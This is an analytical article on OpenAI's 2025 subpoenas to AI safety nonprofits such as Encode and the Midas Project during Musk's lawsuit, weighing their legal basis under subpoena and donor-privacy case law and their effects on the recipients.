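| Subject | What OpenAI wanted | Known recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, Meta and Mark Zuckerberg | Records of any contact with them about OpenAI, and of any part they played in the group's work | Encode, the Midas Project, San Francisco Foundation |
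| Funders | The name of every funder, with "the amount and date" of each gift | All the groups Page knew of |
| OpenAI's structure | Everything on its "governance or organizational structure" and any possible change to it | All the groups Page knew of, and the San Francisco Foundation |
| Bills | Everything on SB 53 (Encode), or on SB 1047 and AB 501 (Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology) | Encode, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology |

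Six of the nine requests to Calvin deal with Musk's circle or with bids for OpenAI. They cover any money Musk gave Encode and any role he had in founding it or in an open letter to OpenAI about the restructuring. Even Mowshowitz, who attacked the subpoenas at length, did not fault OpenAI for asking about Musk's donations.

OpenAI's subpoena to a small AI policy group named Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, because of Musk's bid. OpenAI had learned that Musk talked to Zuckerberg about possible financing for the bid, and had subpoenaed Meta in June, according to *OpenAI lawyers question Meta's role in Elon Musk's $97B takeover bid*. Meta told the court that it had not joined the bid. None of this explains why a nonprofit would have had any records of the deal.

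Two of the six requests also name the Future of Life Institute, which Musk had funded in 2015. Calvin said that the documents about Musk and Zuckerberg did not exist, but Encode may well have had some about the institute, which funds it. Those documents would have shown a relationship that Encode now lists on its own website.

The request about funders was broader than the ones about Musk because it covered every donor to Encode, regardless of how much they gave or whether they had any connection to AI. OpenAI worded it more carefully than the rest, asking for documents "sufficient to show" the funding, so a single list could have satisfied it. Handing over that list would have taken little work, but it would have exposed donors who had nothing to do with Musk.

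The request about OpenAI's structure was not limited to Musk, and it was probably the most dangerous one for the Midas Project. The group had just spent months compiling *The OpenAI Files*, partly from confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees, and it held private information about people who had signed its open letter. Johnston said that OpenAI was in effect asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the restructuring.

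The San Francisco Foundation had a similar experience. Judith Bell, its chief impact officer, told Field that OpenAI asked a few specific questions about Musk, Zuckerberg and Meta, then asked for everything related to OpenAI's structure and governance. She called it a "fishing expedition" to find out what the foundation was planning.

The request about SB 53 is the hardest to connect to the lawsuit. OpenAI asked Encode for "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", including any involvement by Musk. Asking only about Musk's involvement would have been enough to learn whether he was behind the bill. The broader request also covered private discussions between Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, and legislators and former OpenAI employees. Johnston's subpoena did not mention SB 53.

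### OpenAI's explanation

Kwon answered Calvin's public complaint on the day it appeared, October 10, 2025. He wrote that Encode had been among the first outsiders to file in support of Musk and had not fully disclosed its funding. He found it strange that a safety group would side with Musk, and said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". He described the subpoena as a routine step that carried no accusation or penalty, and said a group with no relevant documents could reply that it had none.

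Asked about the Midas Project, Kwon wrote that after Musk sued, several organizations, "some of them suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", had run campaigns supporting Musk's opposition to the restructuring. He said OpenAI wanted to know who was paying for them and whether they were coordinating. He called the word "all" in the SB 53 request standard language that lawyers for the two sides would normally narrow through negotiation.

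O'Leary described the aim even more broadly, telling the San Francisco Standard that it was transparency about who funded the groups and whether those backers "hold direct equity stakes in competitors". She accused the groups of dodging the question.

OpenAI had reason to fear Musk. He ran a rival company, was suing OpenAI, attacked it on a social network he owned, and had tried to buy it. Someone with those aims and that much money might well have funded sympathetic nonprofits, and would have had good reason to hide it.

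### How well the explanation holds up

Encode supported some of Musk's arguments in court, so Kwon had a factual basis for asking about its brief, but his inference from the brief is less convincing. The AI researcher Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied that most people in AI safety were skeptical of the restructuring, so a safety group's opposition to it needed no special explanation. Page added that all four groups he had looked at had publicly criticized Musk.

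Kwon and Page also disagreed about how open Encode had been about its funding. Kwon complained that Encode had not disclosed it fully. Page pointed out that the brief includes funding information, and argued that OpenAI could have read it there if it only wanted to know who had paid for Encode's part in the case. Both can be right, since a funding statement for one brief doesn't list all of an organization's donors.

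All the recipients that have publicly addressed whether they take Musk's money have denied taking it for this work. Calvin said that Musk doesn't fund Encode and that its staff have never spoken to him. Johnston told Field that the Midas Project had brought in less than $75,000 the previous year, so if Musk was funding it, "he'd have to be very thrifty about it". The Future of Life Institute did receive a large gift from Musk, but in 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI.

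According to Bell, the San Francisco Foundation's staff met OpenAI's representatives to discuss the restructuring months before the subpoena, and told them that the foundation had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise. A company in a lawsuit need not take a critic's word for that, and a formal reply to a subpoena carries more weight than a remark in a meeting. But Kwon's advice that a group could simply reply that it had nothing seems less helpful when the foundation had already told OpenAI it had no ties to Musk.

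His description of the Midas Project as "suddenly newly formed" is partly right. The group was only about a year old when OpenAI served it. But Johnston started it in the summer of 2024, months before OpenAI announced the restructuring plan that December, and its first campaign was about a different company. The group did appear after Musk first sued, as Kwon said, but that doesn't show that anyone created it to help Musk.

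O'Leary's question about shares in competitors has more basis than the groups' denials suggest. Jaan Tallinn, whose fund has supported Encode and the Midas Project, was an early investor in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's closest competitors. The groups' denials that Musk pays for their work do not address this tie, and readers of their criticism of OpenAI might want to know about it.

Yet OpenAI's lawyers do not seem to have been looking for Tallinn. None of the nine requests to Calvin names him or Anthropic, and only the general demand for all funders would have identified him. They could also have found him without a subpoena, since his name is in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's public grant lists. His shares are relevant to how independent these groups are, but much less so to the claim before the court, which was that Musk harassed OpenAI.

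Kwon also said that OpenAI had never opposed SB 53 and had only offered comments to align it with other standards. OpenAI's letter to Newsom's office makes this doubtful. In it, the company urged California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the EU's code of practice. Calvin said this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the law's main requirements (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*).

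Whether one calls that opposition or harmonization, OpenAI was trying to change the bill, and a sponsor's private messages about it would have helped. This doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted the messages for lobbying. The technology journalist Timothy Lee suggested that OpenAI had simply hired aggressive lawyers and not supervised them closely. He had covered such cases for 20 years and had never heard of a company behaving like this.

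Lee's explanation would account for why the requests were so broad and why nobody removed the first half of the one about SB 53. It fits less well with Kwon's later response. Kwon could have blamed an overzealous law firm but instead defended the requests as normal, so even if OpenAI's leaders did not choose the wording, they stood by it once they had seen it.

### Reactions among OpenAI's staff

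Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticized the company within hours of Calvin's account. Writing in a personal capacity, and at what he called "possibly a risk to my whole career", he said that "this doesn't seem great" and that OpenAI should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI, but thought the company could fight him with already public material.

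Achiam compared the episode to what he considered OpenAI's worst crisis, the discovery in 2024 that it had pressed departing employees into agreements not to criticize it. OpenAI had corrected that mistake quickly, and he concluded from it that the company could lose people's trust if it even seemed to be targeting "the little guy". He did not give a view on SB 53, and he still described OpenAI as an organization that wants to do the right thing.

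His comments deserve more weight than most of the criticism because he had something to lose by making them and accepted much of OpenAI's case against Musk. They are not evidence of why OpenAI sent the subpoenas, since he did not claim to have taken part in the decision. Steven Adler, a former employee, suspected that almost nobody at OpenAI had known about the subpoenas.

Helen Toner, who was on the OpenAI board that briefly fired Altman in 2023, also spoke up, praising some of the company's safety work but condemning "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work". Her criticism was less surprising than Achiam's because she had been in open conflict with Altman for two years.

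### What has emerged since

OpenAI learned little from Encode. Calvin says that Encode sent a written objection explaining why it would not hand over its private communications, and that OpenAI never replied. Kwon likewise said that Encode's lawyers refused to provide some of the material and said the rest did not exist. By October 10 the period for gathering evidence was over, and Kwon complained that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered.

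OpenAI did not ask the court to enforce its subpoena of Encode, which suggests that it only mildly suspected Encode of being a front for Musk, or that its lawyers expected to lose. At the end of August, a magistrate judge had already blocked further demands for evidence about Musk's bid and Meta's part in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*).

On April 6, 2026, three weeks before the trial, OpenAI's Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk in his efforts to block the restructuring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

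News reports on the trial's three weeks of testimony, including from Musk, Altman and Brockman, describe no evidence that Musk had paid any of the seven groups. This supports the groups' denials only modestly, because the jury ruled on whether Musk had brought his claims in time, and neither side needed to prove who funded OpenAI's critics to win on that point.

Public information about these groups' funding comes from the groups themselves and their funders. Encode does not name Musk among its funders, but some of its individual donors remain anonymous, as do most of the people who donated to the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity.

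## When a subpoena to a critic is fair and when it is intimidation

OpenAI's lawyers could ask for those donors' names without a judge's permission. Under Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer in a federal lawsuit can sign a subpoena and send it to anyone who may have evidence. A judge reviews it only if somebody objects. This saves the courts a great deal of work, because most recipients are businesses such as banks and phone companies, which hand over a few records without complaint. But it leaves recipients to work out, usually with a lawyer's help, whether a demand is reasonable.

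### How a subpoena becomes an order

Many courts require subpoenas to be delivered in person, so process servers routinely go to people's homes. The visits to Calvin's and Johnston's homes, though unpleasant, are therefore weak evidence of OpenAI's intentions. The reason for subpoenaing each man personally is less clear, since Encode and the Midas Project already had to search their staff's work messages. The personal subpoenas mainly extended the search to private phones and accounts.

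A recipient can refuse by sending written objections within 14 days, or sooner if the subpoena sets an earlier date for handing over documents. Counting from August 19, the Midas Project had until September 2 at the latest. Once the recipient objects, it doesn't have to produce the disputed documents unless a court orders it to. The sender can then negotiate, give up, or file a motion to compel, normally in the federal court nearest the recipient. A recipient who doesn't want to wait can ask the court to quash (cancel) the subpoena. Ignoring the subpoena is dangerous because a judge can hold the recipient in contempt.

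The subpoenas were less threatening than they looked, at least to someone who knew the rules. Lawyers told Johnston that the requests were "unreasonable" and that he didn't have to produce everything, Field reported. Johnston later wrote that OpenAI's demand might have worked on him if he had been a little less experienced.

OpenAI subpoenaed Meta in June, Meta objected in July, and OpenAI asked the court in August to make Meta comply, according to *OpenAI lawyers question Meta’s role in Elon Musk’s $97B takeover bid*. Meta answered that OpenAI should get the documents from Musk and xAI. Musk's lawyers said he and xAI had already handed over documents about the bid, Malay Mail (2025) reported. On August 29 the magistrate judge, who handles evidence disputes for the trial judge, ruled that this line of inquiry had to wait.

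### Relevance, proportionality and burden

A judge deciding such a motion starts with relevance. Under Rule 26, a party may ask for anything that isn't privileged, bears on a claim or defense in the case, and is proportional to the case's needs. The relevance standard is loose, and the material need not be usable at trial. To judge proportionality, courts consider the importance of the issues, the amount of money at stake, the parties' resources, who already has access to the information, how much it would help resolve the case, and whether the burden outweighs the benefit. A magistrate judge set out these tests in the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026), after Musk's companies X Corp. and xAI tried to compel OpenAI to produce evidence in a separate lawsuit and OpenAI objected.

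The amount at stake favored OpenAI, because Musk eventually sought up to $134 billion and almost any nonprofit's legal bill is small by comparison. But if that were the only test, a party to a big enough lawsuit could demand anything from anyone. The judge must also consider what the documents would add to the case. A single record of a payment from Musk would have helped OpenAI more than 10,000 emails between campaigners about charity law.

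Rule 45 also requires the sender of a subpoena to take reasonable steps to avoid undue burden or expense for the recipient, and a court can penalize a lawyer who neglects this duty. People outside the lawsuit usually get more protection than the parties because they have nothing to win from it. They often argue that the sender should have asked the other party first. In *Benjamin Mann motion to quash deposition subpoena* (2025), lawyers for Mann, an Anthropic co-founder who used to work at OpenAI, argued that the people suing OpenAI had not tried to get the same information from the company. If the court would not quash the subpoena, they wanted it to make the plaintiffs finish seeking information from OpenAI before questioning Mann, and to limit the length and subjects of the questioning.

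The watchdogs could have made a similar argument, since Musk was a party and OpenAI could ask him whom he had paid. But their argument would have been weaker than Mann's, because OpenAI suspected Musk of hiding payments and so had a good reason to ask the supposed recipients too.

### The right to keep supporters private

A demand can be relevant and easy to answer and still be improper if answering it would drive away an organization's members or donors. This protection comes from *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). Alabama's attorney general had sued to expel the civil rights group from the state, and a judge ordered it to produce the names and addresses of its members there. It refused, and the judge fined it $100,000. The NAACP showed that members had lost jobs and faced threats of violence after their names came out in the past. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the group.

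The justices also rejected Alabama's argument that any reprisals would come from private citizens, reasoning that the state's order would have made those reprisals possible. This matters for OpenAI's subpoenas because, although the First Amendment restrains governments and not companies, a judge who compels a critic to hand over its donor list is exercising government power.

*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) tightened the rules for demands that reach many donors at once. California collected the names of major donors from tens of thousands of charities and rarely used them to investigate anyone. Six justices held that the state had to tailor such a demand narrowly to an important interest, even though most of the donors had no particular reason to fear reprisals. California could have used narrower tools, such as a subpoena to a charity it suspected of wrongdoing.

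The closest precedent is *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), because one side in a civil lawsuit wanted the other's internal campaign messages. Two couples challenging Proposition 8, California's ban on same-sex marriage, had requested them from the ban's official sponsors. The sponsors swore that disclosure would make them less willing to take part in future campaigns. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, blocked the request and set out a test. A group that wants to withhold documents must offer some evidence that disclosure would discourage people from joining, donating or speaking freely. If it does, the other side must show that the documents are highly relevant, that its request is carefully tailored, and that it can't get the information elsewhere.

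*Perry* protects private messages among the core group of people who plan a campaign, but not everything they send to outsiders, which is an important limit for lobbying groups. Encode's internal discussions of how to pass SB 53 would fit well within that protection. Calvin complained most about having to turn over messages he had sent to legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees, and *Perry* protects those least clearly.

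The Supreme Court again considered donor records in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, decided unanimously on April 29, 2026. New Jersey's then attorney general, Matthew Platkin, had subpoenaed a chain of anti-abortion pregnancy centers for information including its donors' identities. The Court held that issuing the subpoena had already injured the group, although no court had enforced it, because the demand would deter donors (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, 2026). The group could therefore sue in federal court without waiting for a state judge to order it to comply, according to Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court reinforces donor privacy protections permitting immediate federal court challenge* (2026). Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that such demands chill association even if only officials would see the names,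 as quoted in Mother Jones' *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers* (2026).

Some coverage made the ruling sound broader than it was. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Anti-Abortion Centers in Subpoena Fight* (2026) reported that the justices found the attorney general's office had likely violated the First Amendment. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court rules for First Choice in landmark donor privacy decision* (2026) describes a narrower ruling on standing, the right to bring a case. The US Supreme Court (2026) sent the dispute back to the lower court.

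*First Choice* came too late for the groups that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, and it might not have helped them much, because it concerned a state official's investigation and the recipient of a Rule 45 subpoena can already go to federal court before anyone enforces it. Watchdogs can still use the Court's view of how donors behave. A lawyer for Encode could now cite nine justices who agreed that people may stop giving as soon as they hear of a demand for donors' names, which would make it easier to meet the first part of the *Perry* test.

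### What the judges in Musk's case decided

No ruling on any of the seven nonprofits' subpoenas is publicly known. The recipients' public accounts mention no motion to compel and no order to produce anything. Encode withheld its private communications, and Johnston had avoided handing over everything requested when he spoke to Field in October 2025. What the other five handed over, if anything, is not public. The judges' rulings on other people's evidence are the best guide to how a motion to compel would have been decided.

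OpenAI's strongest ground for asking about Musk was its harassment counterclaim. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Loses Court Bid to Dismiss OpenAI's Harassment Claim* (2025) reported that Judge Gonzalez Rogers let the counterclaim stand on August 12, 2025. But *Sam Altman finally stood up to Elon Musk* reports that she also split the case in two, postponing the counterclaim until after the trial of Musk's own claims. Encode had received its subpoenas days before her ruling. The Midas Project received its subpoenas a week later, when any evidence of harassment by proxy had become much less urgent.

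That same month, a judge was reconsidering a decision that had let OpenAI seek evidence about Musk's acquisition efforts and his past plans for the company. The judge cited how much discovery (the formal gathering of evidence) OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening". Calvin took the criticism as a rebuke of OpenAI's conduct in general, and Mowshowitz used it against Kwon's defense of the Encode subpoena. The remark partly supports them because it suggests that the court thought OpenAI was overreaching, but the decision under reconsideration was about Musk's plans for OpenAI, not about critics' donors or lobbying.

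The court was willing to compel an outsider when the request was specific. In October 2025, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, to give Musk's lawyers a memo about Greg Brockman, according to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025). Gonzalez Rogers upheld the order two weeks later. She noted that OpenAI's board had reviewed the memo before firing Altman in 2023 (MLex, 2025). Musk's side knew from Sutskever's testimony that he could produce the memo. OpenAI had no comparable lead on Encode or the Midas Project, and it asked them for whole categories of documents.

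The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), issued that March, set out what the jury could hear. Gonzalez Rogers found Musk's credibility and potential financial incentives "directly at issue", and his political activities relevant to the extent that he had tried to use political power to harm competitors. Both findings help OpenAI. But she repeatedly refused to let side issues become "mini-trials". She barred OpenAI's witnesses from describing the specifics of its negotiations with the California and Delaware attorneys general over the restructuring, and excluded the resulting agreement with California. The order shows which subjects the judge thought central, but it doesn't settle what OpenAI could have demanded from outsiders a few months earlier, because lawyers can ask for more before a trial than they may use in it.

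### Applying the tests to the four groups of requests

The request about Musk's money and involvement is the easiest to defend. If Musk had secretly paid a group to attack OpenAI, the payment would have been evidence for the harassment counterclaim, and perhaps of his motives for suing. Michael Page, a former litigator who condemned the subpoenas, accepted that OpenAI had a right to such evidence from outsiders if it had good grounds and asked narrowly.

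James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field it was "really hard" to see how Musk's funding of nonprofits would be relevant to the lawsuit, especially since the links looked so speculative. Page is more convincing on relevance, because the counterclaim was about exactly this kind of conduct. Grimmelmann's doubt about the links is better founded, since OpenAI's main evidence against most of the groups was that they disliked the restructuring.

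A court would probably still have allowed OpenAI to make a short request to each group for records sufficient to show any money from Musk, his companies or people acting for them. If a group had no such records, OpenAI could have accepted a sworn statement saying so. OpenAI had a weaker case for its questions about Meta, Zuckerberg and the takeover bid. After August 29, it could not even pursue those questions with Meta, which was far more likely to have the documents.

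The best argument for demanding a full list of funders is that Musk could have used an intermediary. If he had given through a donor-advised fund, a group might truthfully say it had never received money from him, and OpenAI would need the name of the charity holding the account to investigate further. A court could also have limited the harm of disclosure by letting only OpenAI's outside lawyers see the names.

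But the same argument would justify demanding the donor list of anyone who agrees with Musk about anything. The list alone also wouldn't have exposed a hidden gift, so OpenAI would have had to subpoena the donors next. Under *Bonta* and *Perry*, it would have needed a better reason for including people with no known link to Musk. OpenAI could have started with a list of intermediaries Musk was known to use, or asked only about gifts above a certain size, since a $50 donor was not going to lead it to Musk.

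OpenAI's best argument for requesting everything about its restructuring is that someone acting for Musk might never mention him, so a search for his name could miss a campaign he was directing. Encode had also argued in court that the public interest favored blocking the restructuring, which gave OpenAI some reason to investigate what lay behind Encode's brief.

However, much of the material would have been useless in the lawsuit. OpenAI had its own governance records, and an email from the Midas Project to a journalist in 2025 could hardly show what Altman had promised Musk a decade earlier. Nearly all of it would also have been irrelevant as evidence of coordination with Musk unless he appeared in it. The burden was also heavy because some of these groups worked mainly on the restructuring.

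The Midas Project could also have claimed the protection courts give to journalists to shield the former OpenAI employees who had spoken to it in confidence. A fight over Johnston's documents would probably have started in a federal court in Oklahoma, where *Perry* isn't binding. But in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1977), the appeals court for that region held that a documentary filmmaker could claim this protection when an energy company demanded his confidential material, even though he didn't work for a newspaper. *The OpenAI Files* is a similar sort of investigation, and its sources had more to fear than most donors.

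OpenAI had some basis for asking about two of the bills. AB 501, as introduced, could have stopped the restructuring, so a secret campaign by Musk to pass it would have fitted the counterclaim closely. Musk had publicly endorsed SB 1047 in 2024, although that is weak evidence that he was behind the groups supporting it.

SB 53 had neither connection. It did nothing to stop the restructuring, and it applied to xAI as well as OpenAI, so it would be an odd way for Musk to attack OpenAI. OpenAI's strongest argument is that the judge later treated Musk's use of political power against competitors as relevant. That would support the part of the request about his involvement in the bill, but not a demand for every message Encode had about SB 53. Under *Perry*, the group's private strategy for passing a law is close to the center of what the First Amendment protects. Kwon was right that lawyers commonly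 narrow such requests in negotiation, but a recipient has to respond to the request as written.

### Why laws against SLAPPs don't help

Grimmelmann compared the subpoenas to Musk's own litigation against nonprofits that had criticized X. In the best-known example, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023, after the nonprofit reported that hate speech had risen on the platform since Musk bought it. The suit was a SLAPP (strategic lawsuit against public participation), which is meant to burden a speaker more than to win. X alleged that the center had broken its terms of service by collecting posts automatically and had gained improper access to data, but it didn't claim that the reports were defamatory. It sought at least tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising.

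California's anti-SLAPP law, passed in 1992, lets the target of such a suit seek early dismissal. If the defendant shows that a claim arises from speech or petitioning on a public issue, the plaintiff must show a probability of winning. Otherwise, the judge strikes the claim and the plaintiff normally pays the defendant's legal fees. In March 2024, Judge Charles Breyer struck X's state-law claims under this law and dismissed its federal computer-access claim under the ordinary dismissal rules. He concluded that X was trying to punish the center for its speech. X appealed the decision.

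OpenAI's subpoenas were not SLAPPs, because OpenAI didn't sue the nonprofits. A small group usually has less to lose from a subpoena than from a lawsuit. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which was sued, could have lost more money than it had, while Encode, which was subpoenaed, risked losing documents, time and legal fees. But the anti-SLAPP law doesn't protect recipients of subpoenas, because a motion under that law asks a judge to strike a legal claim, and a subpoena makes no claim against its recipient. They object under Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure instead.

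Rule 45 offers some help with costs, but mostly to people whose objections fail. If a court orders someone outside the lawsuit to produce documents over their objection, it must protect them from significant expense. In *Legal Voice v. Stormans* (2013), the Ninth Circuit held that $20,000 was significant for a women's rights nonprofit and that the party demanding the documents should pay much of it. A group that objects successfully by letter, as Encode seems to have done, is never ordered to produce anything and so can't use this rule. It can ask for its legal fees as a penalty, but its lawyers then have to do more work to convince a judge that the sender failed to take reasonable care. The Ninth Circuit also held in *Legal Voice* that asking for too much and losing isn't enough on its own to justify a penalty.

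### Motive and effect

Whether a subpoena is intimidation depends on the sender's motive. OpenAI was intimidating its critics if it sent the subpoenas, or made them broader, so that the expense and worry would discourage those critics. Legal pressure is the expense and risk that legal process places on a critic, whatever the sender intended, so an honest but careless lawyer can create as much of it as one who means to intimidate.

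The SB 53 request is the best evidence of a bad motive, since the lawsuit explains so little of it. OpenAI's conduct after sending the subpoenas also doesn't look like an urgent search for evidence. Calvin says nobody answered Encode's written objection, and if so, the negotiation that Kwon described as normal never narrowed the request. Kwon said the two sides' lawyers had civil exchanges, but these may have taken place before the objection. OpenAI also served the Future of Life Institute on October 2, eight days before Kwon announced that discovery was closed. The institute would have had 14 days to object, until October 16, so OpenAI had little chance of getting anything from an unwilling recipient in time.

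Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's subpoenas were not meant to intimidate. OpenAI pursued Meta harder than any nonprofit, and nobody thinks it was trying to frighten Meta into silence. Its lawyers evidently believed that Musk had been recruiting allies, and they had found that he had at least tried to recruit Zuckerberg. Lawyers who believe that may send broad requests to many people and organizations without thinking much about who receives them, then drop the requests that meet resistance. The deadline for gathering evidence could also explain a late subpoena, because litigants often rush to send requests before it passes.

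The evidence is enough to call the broader requests unfair, but not to prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. OpenAI could have made its case much stronger at little cost by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees, which Grimmelmann suggested would have shown good faith. He thought such demands might suit a fight between companies the size of X and OpenAI, but called it "really oppressive" to aim them at nonprofits. His judgment is about the effect on the recipients, so it would hold even if everyone at OpenAI had acted in good faith. The former employees who had confided in the Midas Project knew that the company had asked for their messages, but they had no way of knowing what its lawyers intended.

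## What the subpoenas cost, and whether critics went quiet

Critics often say that OpenAI's subpoenas had a chilling effect, meaning that fear of legal or other consequences stopped people from speaking or cooperating lawfully. The recipients complained of several kinds of harm. They lost money and working time, and one could not get insurance. They also worried about their sources and donors, and at least one chose its public words more carefully. These harms need separate evidence, because the size of a group's legal bill doesn't show whether it became more cautious. Nearly all the evidence comes from the recipients.

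### Legal bills and lost time

Calvin told Field that free legal help had saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The estimate is loose, but Calvin is a lawyer and should know roughly what such work costs. Grimmelmann, the Cornell law professor, also expected the subpoenas to be expensive. Complying would require a thorough search of records and detailed written answers, and he thought fighting the demand in court would cost just as much.

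A bill of that size would have hurt the Midas Project far more than Encode. The Midas Project's revenue the year before was under $75,000, so a $30,000 bill would have equaled more than 40% of it. In his 2024 appeal on Manifund, Johnston wrote that an extra $30,000 would let him hire a second full-time employee. His actual legal costs aren't public.

He was still the group's only employee when Field interviewed him in October 2025, so any time he spent finding a lawyer, comparing notes with other recipients or going through old messages left nobody at the Midas Project to read safety frameworks.

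Encode had more people but was busier. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that the subpoenas arrived during intense negotiations over SB 53, when the bill was close to reaching the governor. The staff had to worry that OpenAI would get their texts, or that their conversations with legislators would leak. She said they took security measures they had not expected to need, but she didn't describe the measures or say how much time they required.

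### Refusals by insurers

Johnston says every insurer he approached for legal insurance after the subpoenas turned him down. At least one told him it was worried about the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands* reports his later explanation that news coverage of the lawsuit had deterred insurance brokers. Neither account gives the number of insurers, the exact type of policy, or any sign that he has since found cover. No insurer has confirmed the story.

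Insurance of this sort usually pays for lawyers when someone sues over what a group has published. Insurers normally exclude disputes that began before the policy did, so a policy bought that fall probably wouldn't have covered the August subpoenas. Johnston lost protection for his future reports. The insurers could have excluded the existing dispute and covered everything else, but they apparently weren't willing to.

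Some of the insurers might have refused him without any subpoena. A one-person nonprofit that accuses rich companies of breaking the law is an unattractive customer, and Johnston has not described trying to get cover before August 2025, so there is no known earlier result to compare. The insurer that named the dispute is better evidence because, by his account, it gave the reason itself.

If Johnston's account is right, this may be the most lasting harm that any recipient has described. A subpoena lapses once the case is over, but insurers often ask applicants about past legal demands. Without insurance, the Midas Project could win a lawsuit over one of its reports and still go bankrupt paying for its defense. The harm to Johnston is the same whether or not OpenAI's lawyers had considered it.

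### Sources and donors

OpenAI's demand for everything about its restructuring covered the Midas Project's messages with former employees who had talked to the group in confidence. In the interview Landymore describes, Johnston said OpenAI also asked about potential investors the group had spoken to.

OpenAI is not publicly known to have learned a source's name from Johnston, but there was a real risk that it would. A former employee may still own OpenAI shares or want another job in the industry, and anyone thinking of calling Johnston that autumn could read that the company had asked for his messages.

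Nobody has publicly said that they stopped talking to a watchdog because of the subpoenas. People who fear exposure are unlikely to say so, but they may also have kept quiet for other reasons. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers speak out, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that more recent firings at OpenAI expose the risks of doing so. An employee who stayed silent in late 2026 might have been thinking of those firings rather than a subpoena from the previous year.

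Some employees may also have found a safer way to raise concerns. Revanur says SB 53 set up a secure channel through which they can warn the California government about risks from models that a company uses only internally. Employees who use that channel are still speaking up, but Johnston would never hear from them.

There is less evidence about the effect on donors. No subpoena recipient has named a donor who left, and some institutions were already wary of the Midas Project in 2024, before any subpoena. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the subpoenas unsettled leaders of other nonprofits and foundations. But those leaders were also uneasy that OpenAI's nonprofit and its business had near-identical boards, and that no rule required the nonprofit to pay out a minimum share of its assets. The article is evidence that possible funders were worried, but not that any of them withdrew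 grants.

### What Encode delayed and softened

Calvin published his full account on October 10, 2025, about two months after the deputy came to his door. He wrote that he had held back because he didn't want to distract from SB 53, which Newsom had signed by then. He had not been completely silent before that. The Decoder cites a San Francisco Standard report, apparently published while the bill was still pending, in which he said OpenAI struggled to believe that Encode's staff "just, like, actually care about this".

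Calvin's delay is at most a borderline case of a chilling effect. He doesn't say he feared what OpenAI would do to him if he spoke. He chose his timing as a campaigner, and he might have held back any other story that threatened to take over the debate. But because he waited, legislators voted on SB 53 without his full account of what OpenAI, which was lobbying over the bill, had demanded from one of the bill's sponsors.

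Revanur's worry about leaked conversations is closer to a chilling effect. If Encode's staff wrote less freely to legislators because OpenAI might read the messages, the subpoenas changed lawful speech even though Encode never handed the messages over. She hasn't said whether this worry prevented any conversations.

Encode also softened its tone. After Calvin's account spread, the group said in a statement that it was reasonable for OpenAI to have concerns about collusion, that the company "wants to be a force for good" and that people criticized OpenAI disproportionately. Qureshi, the interviewer, told Revanur that this read like an attempt to appease OpenAI. Revanur replied that the statement also said OpenAI's conduct fell well below the standard it should meet, and that Encode would face the company's lobbyists in every state where it worked. She wanted to be able to work with OpenAI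 later.

Her explanation is plausible, because a lobbying group needs its opponents to keep talking to it. She thinks she was proved right when OpenAI later backed the Illinois bill requiring third-party audits, a kind of rule it had opposed in the debate over SB 53. She also says Encode's relationship with the company has improved. But an intimidated group could give the same explanation. The statement is the clearest sign of restraint by any recipient, and Encode had the most to gain of any of them from good relations with OpenAI.

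### Output before and after

Encode may have held back briefly, but four months later Calvin publicly rejected OpenAI's claim that its safety framework was ambiguous. The other subpoena recipients with a traceable record also kept criticizing the company.

| | Year before the subpoenas | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Midas Project | *The OpenAI Files*, an open letter with over 10,000 signatures, and a tool for writing to the attorneys general | An allegation under SB 53, two investigations in April 2026 and one in June |
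| Encode | A court brief, the Not For Private Gain campaign and work on SB 53 | Calvin's account of the subpoenas and his criticism of OpenAI's compliance |
| Future of Life Institute | A safety index grading OpenAI | Two more editions of the index, and a podcast episode about the subpoenas |
| San Francisco Foundation | A petition on the nonprofit's assets | Public criticism of the subpoenas and the restructuring |

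By this count, the Midas Project went from at least three projects aimed at OpenAI or its restructuring to at least four aimed at the company or its political allies. The projects took different amounts of work. *The OpenAI Files* took months, while Johnston described the letter-writing tool as a simple workflow.

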